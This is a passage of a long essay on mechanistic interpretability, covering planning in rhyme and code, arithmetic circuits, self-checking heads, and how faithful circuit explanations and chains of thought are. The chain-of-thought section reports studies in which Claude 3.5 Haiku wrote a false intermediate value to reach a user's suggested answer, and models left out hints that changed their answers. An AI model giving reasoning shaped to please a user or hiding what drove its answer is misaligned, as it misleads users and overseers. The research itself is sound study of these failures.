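In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes that word and makes the model write something that leads up to it. They studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. Given the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the largest model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit behind "laid" mostly became active late in the line. Features that mark the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought over features for the sound of "stayed". This is much closer to improvisation than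 to the planning Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Without any intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. The replacement also changed the middle of the second line, but that change didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the new features still in place, the models produced the new rhyme about as often from their original second line as from the changed one.

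This seems to conflict with the findings of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models. However, Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line visible to the model and the steering switched on, both of which strongly influence the last word. Maar and colleagues removed both, which would make a weak influence from the middle of the line easier to detect. The two results are compatible if the middle of the line weakly influences the rhyme but the model hardly depends on that influence.

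In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that represented "habit" early and also shaped the words before it. Features for speech sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", seem to have combined at the last moment to select the word. Haiku and Gemma both completed the couplet with a rhyme but seem to have used different methods.

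Models plan more readily over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". On examples that needed "an", the largest model Hanna and Ameisen tested was right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The smallest models' preference for the more common word fits McCoy and colleagues' account of how training on text shapes errors. Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely on examples the models had got right, and strengthening those features fivefold made it much more likely on examples they had got wrong.

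Hanna and Ameisen suggest two reasons why longer plans are rare. Preparing for a word takes a different mechanism in each kind of context, so a network may first learn easier ways to reduce its error. In pretraining, the text also supplies the correct "an" even when the model fails to predict it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may favor planning more strongly.

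### A rhyme and a good line

The account of Haiku does well on several of the tests for an explanation. It explains why the line ended in "rabbit" rather than "habit", it identifies parts of the model, and changing those parts had the effects it predicted. It covers some poems in one model, and studies of other models show that it doesn't extend to all of them.

The graph doesn't explain why a poem is good. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" is not a very good line, since it compares hunger to an animal rather than to the animal's hunger. The graph explains why the model wrote "like", but it would explain that equally well if the comparison were apt. The experiments score rhymes, inserted words and the way a line leads up to them, but they don't test why a model avoids a stale rhyme or ends a poem at the right point. A couplet is also too short to show how an image develops over several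 stanzas.

### Following a variable through a program

Code has an advantage over verse for researchers, because exact rules define what each line of a program does. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer, with 37.8 million weights, to follow such rules in very simple programs. Each program had 17 lines. The first 16 each set a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and the model had to give the value of the variable named on the last line. For example, if b = 8, q = b and z = q, then z is 8. These chains had up to four steps, and other lines formed irrelevant chains to make simple pattern-matching unreliable.

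The network learned in three phases. By training step 800, it had learned to answer with a digit but got only about 12% of programs right, little better than guessing among ten digits. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because it had learned to give the number on the first line or sometimes the second. This often worked because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later, accuracy rose sharply again and eventually passed 99.9%, however long the chain was.

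To find out how the final network did this, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain, copied activations from the altered run into the original one, and checked which of them made the network output the new digit. In the example, the value moved from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the question about z. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses a procedure instead of learning a separate one for each chain length.

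The researchers also found 10 directions in the activations that encoded digits and 26 that encoded variable names. Swapping only these directions between programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time for digits and 87% for names. The account is incomplete for programs with four-step chains, where the copying tests traced the value only through the second step, although the network still answered correctly.

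Wu and colleagues' network kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line of a program with a longer chain, the digit went straight to the final position after the first layer, and the general procedure overrode the shortcut only when necessary. This network is closer to Beckmann and Queloz's "motley mix" than to the modular-addition network, in which training removed the memorised answers once the general method had formed.

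Wu and colleagues trained their network only on this task, so its mechanism may not exist in a language model. They cite an earlier study of a Llama model with 13 billion weights, which found components that retrieve the values of variables in several arithmetic tasks. This suggests that larger models have a similar mechanism, at least for simple problems.

### Program states and errors

Besides passing values along, a program changes the state of something, such as a file or the position of a robot. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on programs for moving around a grid. The training text introduced each program with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but never showed the states in between. Probes could still read these intermediate states from the model's activations, and became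 more accurate as training went on.

A probe might have learned to run the programs itself, using only the commands it could read from the activations. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands and trained new probes to read the states that would then result. The new probes did worse, so the original ones were probably reading something the model had already computed. But this test doesn't alter the model, so it gives no direct evidence of how the model uses the states when it writes code.

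Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature that responds to mistakes in code, such as a misspelt variable name. It responds in several programming languages, but not to misspellings in ordinary English. When researchers strengthened the feature on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they suppressed it on faulty code, the model predicted the output of the corrected code. These results show that the feature affects how the model handles a bug, but they don't explain how earlier layers detect one, which is the harder part of debugging.

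### Planning in short programs

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in code as well as verse. They tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B on 60 basic Python tasks that it could solve. They called a feature a plan if it promoted a later token and if suppressing it removed that token altogether and changed both the next token and at least one token in between. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11. The other 36 received neither label, and the researchers found no clear rule for when the model planned and when it improvised.

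One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before the model wrote its first line of working code, which sorts the digits, a feature was promoting the word "sort". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began by defining a variable called "max_num", never sorted the digits, and failed the tests.

In another, less convincing example, the task was to calculate the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing features for "2" made the model switch from this formula to a method that gave wrong answers. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. But the instructions ask for a function to find the nth tetrahedral number, so "find" comes before "tetrahedral". Because the model's attention covers only the preceding text, the activation at "find" would be the same if the task were about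 prime numbers. The feature may contribute to the "2" later on, but at "find" it cannot be a plan for this formula.

On the same task, the base version of Gemma 2 2B got the formula wrong. It had features promoting the correct "2" and others promoting a minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula, so these features explain this particular bug. The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the instruction-tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. Nainani and colleagues therefore think that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans it could already form.

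### From 17 lines to 535,000

Coding agents now do far larger jobs. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, had about 535,000 lines of code, about 30,000 times as many as one of Wu and colleagues' programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner reports porting it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

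Wu and colleagues' programs differ from a port in both kind and length, and the difference in kind matters more. Their programs contain no loops, functions or conditions, while the new code in a port has to behave like the old code under different rules. Zig programmers release memory by hand, for example, while Rust's compiler enforces rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data. To translate a function, a model may have to use code in several other files to work out which part owns the data. Tracking variables is probably part of that skill, but none of these studies describes a circuit for all of it.

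Accuracy on single lines isn't enough to explain the result either. If a model got 99.9% of lines right, a port of this size would still contain about 535 wrong ones. Coding agents usually compile their code, run tests, read the error messages and try again. How the model finds and corrects its mistakes may therefore explain much of its success in producing a working port, and the compiler and tests, which are outside the model, explain part of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a mechanistic explanation covers only the network. A complete account of Claude's circuits would explain how it turns an error message into a repair, but explaining why so many errors were found would also require describing the compiler.

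### Findings that would settle each case

For rhyme, the most informative experiment would combine the methods of these studies. Researchers would change the planned word at the newline in a large current model, across many new poems, while blocking later positions from reading the rhyme directly from the first line. They would then remove the first line, switch off the steering, and check whether the new second line led to the new ending about as strongly as ordinary lines lead to theirs. If it did, planning would explain how that model rhymes in general. If the ending changed but the words before it did not prepare for it, the model would only be storing the rhyme at the newline until it is needed.

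To explain why some lines are better than others, researchers would need pairs of lines that rhyme equally well but get different ratings from readers who do not know where the lines came from. They would then have to find a difference inside the model that predicts readers' preferences on new poems, and show that changing it makes the model's lines better or worse without altering the topic or the rhyme.

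For code, the experiment needs a model that can carry out a large port and a fact that the new code must respect, such as which function releases a block of memory. Researchers would change the model's internal record of that fact without changing the text it reads. If the record guides the port, the model should write code consistent with the false record everywhere the fact matters, including in other files. The account should also predict which functions the model will mistranslate before it translates them. If the change affected only the next few tokens, or worked in one file but not another, the ability would more likely depend on many local mechanisms and on the compiler and tests that catch their mistakes.

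## Reasoning and arithmetic inside the model

A coding agent repairing its own mistakes reasons partly inside the network and partly in text that it writes and then reads back. In a single pass through its layers, a model can combine two facts or add two numbers without writing out the steps, so researchers have to look for them in its activations. Anyone can read the steps in a chain of thought, but those steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

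### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". Haiku could have reached this answer by first identifying Texas, as a person probably would, or by going directly from Dallas to Austin if the two often appeared near the word "capital" in its training data. The attribution graph showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the logit of "Austin". Other arrows ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

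The researchers then changed the features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote the name of a capital made it complete the sentence with something that isn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the prompt. An association between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain that answer.

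The swap is good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step that could also work with a different state. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place was not a US state, so the mechanism may be less general than "find the capital of any region". This example is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

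### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features responds to the approximate size of the numbers and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another group responds to the last digits, 6 and 9, and activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Children learn a different method, in which they add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1.

The approximate sum, 92, and the last digit, 5, together determine the answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer. The approximate sum can be off by up to 4 without changing the answer, and the model never has to carry a 1 because the approximate sum already includes the carry.

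When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method children learn, including the carried 1. The graph for this second prompt contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that its way of adding developed separately during training. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

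The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts that are not about arithmetic. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next token should be the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, Haiku predicted 1998. A table of memorised sums would not explain why the same feature helps to predict the year of a journal volume.

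### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied arithmetic in four open models with up to 70 billion weights. They copied activations between short problems such as "226 − 68 =" to find which parts of a model mattered. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 hidden units in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough to account for most of the model's performance on these problems.

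Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is most active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, to whether a number is even or to its remainder after division. The table shows how four invented units of this kind could produce the answer to 226 − 68. Each unit adds 1 to the logits of the numbers that fit its pattern.

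| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | From 140 to 160 | Even | Remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each of the four units fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all four. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules that work in combination. They assigned 91% of the most important units to types of rule they had defined in advance.

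Researchers tested the account by switching off all the units for one type of rule. On problems the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. A drop to zero would have been surprising, since several types of rule contribute to every answer. The researchers then chose units to suit each problem, using only its numbers and its correct answer. Switching these off reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units for rules that did not apply.

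The account also partly explains errors. On problems Llama got wrong, the relevant units gave the correct answer a smaller total boost than on problems it got right, even though there were slightly more of them. Some units also fail to activate when they should, such as a unit for even numbers that is inactive for 226.

Nikankin and colleagues report that the circuit accounts for 96% of Llama's performance. This figure measures how well the circuit alone preserves the logit of the correct answer, and only on problems that Llama had already solved. They also warn that they defined the rule types themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

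"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it examines do arithmetic with heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. In the modular-addition network, a general method replaced a memorised table during training. The paper found no such change in Pythia, the only one of its models whose training could be followed. Pythia relied on heuristics from the earliest stage at which it was good at arithmetic.

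### Patterns made of arbitrary words

Some problems leave less room for rules about particular inputs. Suppose that a text contains three lines:

lamp river lamp
stone kite stone
cup frog

The next word should be "cup", because the first and third words of each line match. Psychologists used patterns like this in 1999 to study whether seven-month-old infants learn rules. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave them to Llama 3 70B with randomly chosen words, so that it couldn't rely on which words usually occur together. It got 95% right after two examples. Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that seem to work in sequence:

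1. In early layers, heads at the third word of each example attend to the matching word. They pass on where that word stands in its line, and largely leave out which word it is. At the second "lamp", this amounts to marking it as "same as the first".
2. In middle layers, heads at the end of the text attend to these marks and predict that the next word will also be the same as the first.
3. In late layers, other heads look up the first word of the unfinished line and raise the logit of "cup".

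To check that the early heads pass on a word's role, the researchers compared examples like "lamp river lamp" with examples like "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it repeats the first word in one and the middle word in the other. Copying the early heads' outputs from the second kind of text to the first moved the logits away from "cup" and towards "frog". The word at that position was the same in both texts, so its identity could not have caused the change.

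Removing any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost nothing. Removing the least relevant heads in the same layers had that effect only when nearly all of them were removed.

Yang and colleagues argue that these findings conflict with the description of language models as stochastic parrots. They are right for this task, because knowing which words tend to occur together doesn't help when the words are random. But the rule involves only one relation, sameness, and the heads' outputs still carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this imperfect abstraction may be why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about it.

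Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on similar patterns to find out when such mechanisms form. They edited a network's record of the third word's role and counted how often the network then gave the other rule's answer. The edit almost never worked when a network had seen only 200 different training examples, and it always worked when the network had seen 100,000 or more. Vocabulary size had a similar effect. The edit worked 5% of the time with 100 words and nearly always with 500 or more.

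The networks with 100 words at first did not respond to the edit, but they had learned to solve new problems, so they must have been using some other method. After much longer training, they too began to respond. Li and Webb showed that this difference also affected behaviour. They trained networks on problems in which half of the words always played one role and half always played the other. These networks did well on new problems of the same kind. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, the networks with 100 words failed, while those with larger vocabularies still succeeded.

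The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help it process symbols, and the edit still worked in at least about 90% of cases on average. Networks with no attention at all showed similar signs of a symbolic mechanism. The account therefore helps explain how the ability arises, since varied data makes shortcuts less useful. Mechanisms can also differ in detail, as these small transformers used the early heads that Yang and colleagues describe but applied the rule in another way.

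### Explaining reasoning or explaining it away

Finding that a model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics might seem to explain its correct answers while removing the reason to believe that it can do arithmetic. Similarly, if we discover that a fortune-teller learns about clients from their clothes and reactions, we can explain why the readings are often accurate, but we no longer have a reason to believe that the fortune-teller can see the future.

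Whether a mechanistic description explains an ability depends on the ability. Llama 3 8B can subtract most numbers below 1,000. Heuristics found inside the model explain this ability, because removing them impairs subtraction in the way the account predicts. The same heuristics are evidence that the model doesn't follow a general procedure that works for numbers of any length, at least when it answers in one pass.

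People use shortcuts too. Many would add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1, and nobody concludes from this that they can't add. For longer numbers they can use a general method, usually with pencil and paper. A language model may be able to do the same by writing out the columns.

Queloz and Beckmann contrast a robust and general procedure with a fragile heuristic. Haiku's method of adding shows that a procedure can be heuristic without being fragile. It gives the right answer whenever the approximate sum is close enough and the last digit is right. The symbol-like mechanism in Llama is closer to a general rule but is also imperfect. A list of the cases in which a method fails is therefore more informative than a label such as "heuristic" or "algorithm". Several mechanisms also often contribute to one answer, as both routes from Dallas to Austin do, which makes the contrast harder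 to apply.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026, describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. By that standard, the route through Texas is a very short piece of reasoning. Haiku's addition is harder to classify, because the approximate sum and the last digit don't follow from each other. An account of either mechanism can be correct whether or not the mechanism counts as reasoning.

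### Three heads that check an answer

To reason at length, a model also has to detect when it has gone wrong or finished. Lee, Sun and colleagues studied this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), using a model with 3 billion weights that they trained on a number puzzle called CountDown. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and for writing out its reasoning, and the model learned a rigid routine. It tries one combination after another, marks each failure "not 28", and writes "this works" when it reaches 40 × 14 / 20.

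From this routine, the researchers knew to look at the point just before the model writes "not" or "this". They guessed that some attention heads compare the latest result with the target number in the prompt. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target when the model had found a solution. When the researchers switched these heads off in 300 puzzles that the model had solved, it almost always failed to recognise its own solution.

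They then narrowed the search to the heads whose weights most strongly activated the later feed-forward units that promote words such as "success". Switching off three heads stopped the checking. The model reached the right combination, labelled it wrong and kept trying others indefinitely. Switching off the "success" units had less effect. The token "this" became less likely but remained the top prediction.

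Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole circuit. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different small groups that also stopped the checking, so these three are necessary in this model but do not fully explain the checking. The researchers repeated the experiment on a larger model, a general reasoning model from DeepSeek with 14 billion weights. With 351 of its 1,920 heads switched off, the model often marked a correct solution as wrong but then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself, so it apparently has further ways of checking.

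CountDown answers are easy to check because the prompt contains the number they have to match. Checking a mathematical proof requires judging whether each step follows from the previous ones, without a target for comparison. Lee and colleagues suspect that models use similar internal states for that kind of checking, but they didn't test this.

Long arguments, like the port of Bun, depend on catching mistakes. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each of 1,000 steps right, the chance that the whole argument is right is about 0.004%. If it also catches 99% of its wrong steps and redoes them, the chance rises to about 90%.

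### Whether the written steps cause the answer

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it emits a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the first layer, and the model can use all of its layers again for the next step. A chain of thought can therefore extend a computation, which is a good reason to expect that some of its text affects the answer.

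The evidence suggests that much of the reasoning text models write has little effect on their answers. Weiyan Shi and colleagues found in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, that between 30% and 60% of the written steps of leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps hardly lowered the models' scores. Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced the correct reasoning in a model's traces with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When the group trained the model only on correct reasoning, the model still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct answer.

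But a step can be useful without changing the answer. In the CountDown puzzle, deleting a failed attempt such as 40 − 14 − 20 would make little difference to the solution, even though the attempt ruled out one possibility. The same is true of a check that finds no error. And if 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal impact, the other 40% to 70% had more.

In 2024 William Merrill and colleagues showed that a string of dots can work in place of readable reasoning. The dots give a model more positions at which to compute, and later positions can use the results. But a dot is the same token regardless of what the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Dots can therefore help with work that a model can do in parallel, but they don't let it perform more dependent operations in sequence than its layers allow. A long proof in which each step depends on the last needs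 text that varies with the intermediate results, although the model may not use that text according to its ordinary meaning.

Kambhampati compares a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this hypothesis, the text a model writes makes it more likely to retrieve something useful from patterns in its training data, rather than describing a procedure. Kambhampati places this process between pattern matching and reasoning. The dots and the irrelevant text fit this idea, but it explains little about which text helps with which problem, and it is harder to apply to a proof that nobody had written before.

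In a prominent criticism, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain difficulty. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this criticism, attributing the result to a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete. Quanta's other sources also accept that findings about small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones. However, a newer model could give correct answers without its written steps causing them.

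Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku's written reasoning with its internal computation and found that they matched on some problems but not others. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its text implied. Haiku can't calculate the cosine of 23,423 in this way. In one test that required this cosine, the last step was to multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to get 4. The features for 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. The actual cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76.

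In this case the answer determined the written steps. Suppressing the features for 4 or 5 made Haiku less likely to write 0.8, and when the user suggested a different answer, the steps changed to match it. For the square root, Haiku reached the correct result whatever the user suggested. The graph could not explain why Haiku relied on the user's suggestion.

Written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since shown that a hint can affect the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, other measures classed as faithful more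 than half of the explanations that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. The hint test detects omitted causes, but not written steps that play no part in the answer.

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described text-based reasoning as a property of current systems that may not last. In December, it reported that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. As models write down less of their reasoning, researchers who want to explain it will have to rely more on evidence from inside the network.

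### The proofs of 2026

Models can now reason at much greater length than they do in these experiments. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing.

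In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two look almost alike, but as tables grow, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent increases much faster. Computer scientists had tried to prove this since the late 1970s.

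None of the interpretability studies above traces reasoning of that length. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* covers two facts or one sum at a time, and Lee and colleagues' puzzles use three or four numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes a detailed analysis of multi-step reasoning, but in a transformer trained only to find paths through a tree. An attribution graph explains a single token, so a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens would need 10,000 graphs, and someone would still have to work out how they fit together.

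A complete set of graphs would also leave out causes outside the network, such as repeated sampling. If one attempt in 10,000 finds the idea a proof needs, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The circuits explain why the chance per attempt is one in 10,000 rather than zero, and the number of attempts explains much of why the model eventually succeeds.

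Someone or something then has to recognise the attempt that worked. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Checking a proof in Lean gives mathematicians reason to be confident in it, but doesn't explain how a model thought of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean as part of its search for proofs, so Lean's results also help explain which proofs the system finds. Bubeck says the model behind the unit distance proof simply reasoned as a person would, without Lean. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of that model's chain of thought, so outsiders can't test which of the original steps mattered.

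When many agents work together, an explanation also has to cover how they divide the problem and what they pass to one another. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The agents' circuits could show how they used an idea, but finding out whether they started with it would also require a record of what they were given.

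Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. To explain how the model found it, researchers would have to identify an internal state that represents the construction, or an important part of it, before the model first writes it down. They would then change that state and see whether the model arrives at a different construction, fails, or finds the same one by another route.

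## How complete, faithful and unique the explanations are

Researchers also change a model's internal states to check circuits they have already found. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind networks' capabilities. By that standard, an account of a circuit should leave out little that matters, match what happens inside the model and fit the evidence better than rival accounts.

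### Choosing between Mary and John

The most studied circuit in any language model does a very small job. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how GPT-2 Small completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and gave it a logit 3.56 higher on average than the other name's. The researchers traced this preference to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main classes carry out three steps:

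1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared and record where it was.
2. At the end of the text, other heads pick up this record and steer later heads' attention away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour this circuit accounts for by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences about three unrelated people. The difference between the two names' logits fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original difference.

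An explanation can score highly and still be incomplete. If a model had two identical circuits and needed only one, an account of either would score 100% but omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference.

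The researchers also tried a simpler circuit, which left out some heads that lower the right name's logit and the backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did. But it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, since removing a few heads at random was enough. Choosing between the two by recovery score alone would therefore have meant choosing the worse account.

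Wang and colleagues also didn't study what the feed-forward layers contribute. They left these layers running in every test of the circuit, but GPT-2 Small cannot do the task if all the feed-forward layers after the first are switched off.

The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model gave the wrong name, "John", a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time. When the added sentence was about John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand why the added sentence causes errors.

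### What the percentage depends on

The figure of 87% also depends on how the researchers switched off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods. They removed individual connections instead of whole heads, used activations from one other sentence instead of an average over many, or made the replacement at every token. Scores ranged from below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary", to above 100%, meaning that it put "Mary" further ahead of "John" than the whole model did. The method closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, which removes connections at specific tokens, typically gave a score well over 100%.

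Even the order of the arithmetic matters. In this invented example, the numbers are differences between the two names' logits:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.5 | 91% or 140% |

Dividing the average differences gives 91%, while averaging the two percentages gives 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The second gives much more weight to prompts on which the model had almost no preference, and Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without those extremes, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the circuit matches the model well on average but often not on a particular sentence.

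Some of this variation is harmless, because the methods test explanations of different things. Replacing a head's output with an average over similar sentences removes information about which name comes next, but keeps the information that a name comes next. Replacing it with zeros removes both. Averaging therefore tests an explanation of why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", while zeroing also tests an explanation of why it wrote a name at all. Miller and colleagues confirmed the point on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. In one of them, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, so it counts as part of the circuit only if the test destroys information about position.

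This explanation doesn't cover everything that changed the score. The order of averaging and the number of sentences used to calculate an average both changed it, but neither is a question about the model.

### Claims as causal estimates

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They should specify their estimand (the exact quantity they are trying to measure), the interventions they consider, and the rival hypotheses their evidence cannot distinguish.

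Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from one layer's activations shows only that the layer contains information about refusal. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can claim that the intervention works on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new attempts to trick the model.

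Joshi and colleagues are more sceptical of claims that a change would have altered the model's answer to a specific prompt, and consider most of them unverifiable without additional controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for simple edits. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is harder to know whether the edit changed only the intended concept.

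*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds error bars to circuit scores. It defines a circuit's score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, and requires each test's score to fall within fixed limits. If scores can range from 0 to 1 and average 0.87 over 100 prompts, a standard bound puts the true average within about 0.14 of that figure with 95% confidence. With 10,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to about 0.014. This bound fails if researchers stop testing when the results look good, or concentrate on prompts where they expect the circuit to fail. Asiaee's method accounts for both. On the Mary-and-John circuits, it confirmed some claims of high fidelity, but some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

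This is a good reply to the complaint that scores are arbitrary. Two researchers who get 87% and 140% no longer contradict each other once they specify the inputs, interventions and arithmetic their claims refer to. The drawback is that "this circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference on 15 sentence templates under average replacement" is a much smaller claim than "this is how GPT-2 finds the indirect object".

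### The unexplained remainder

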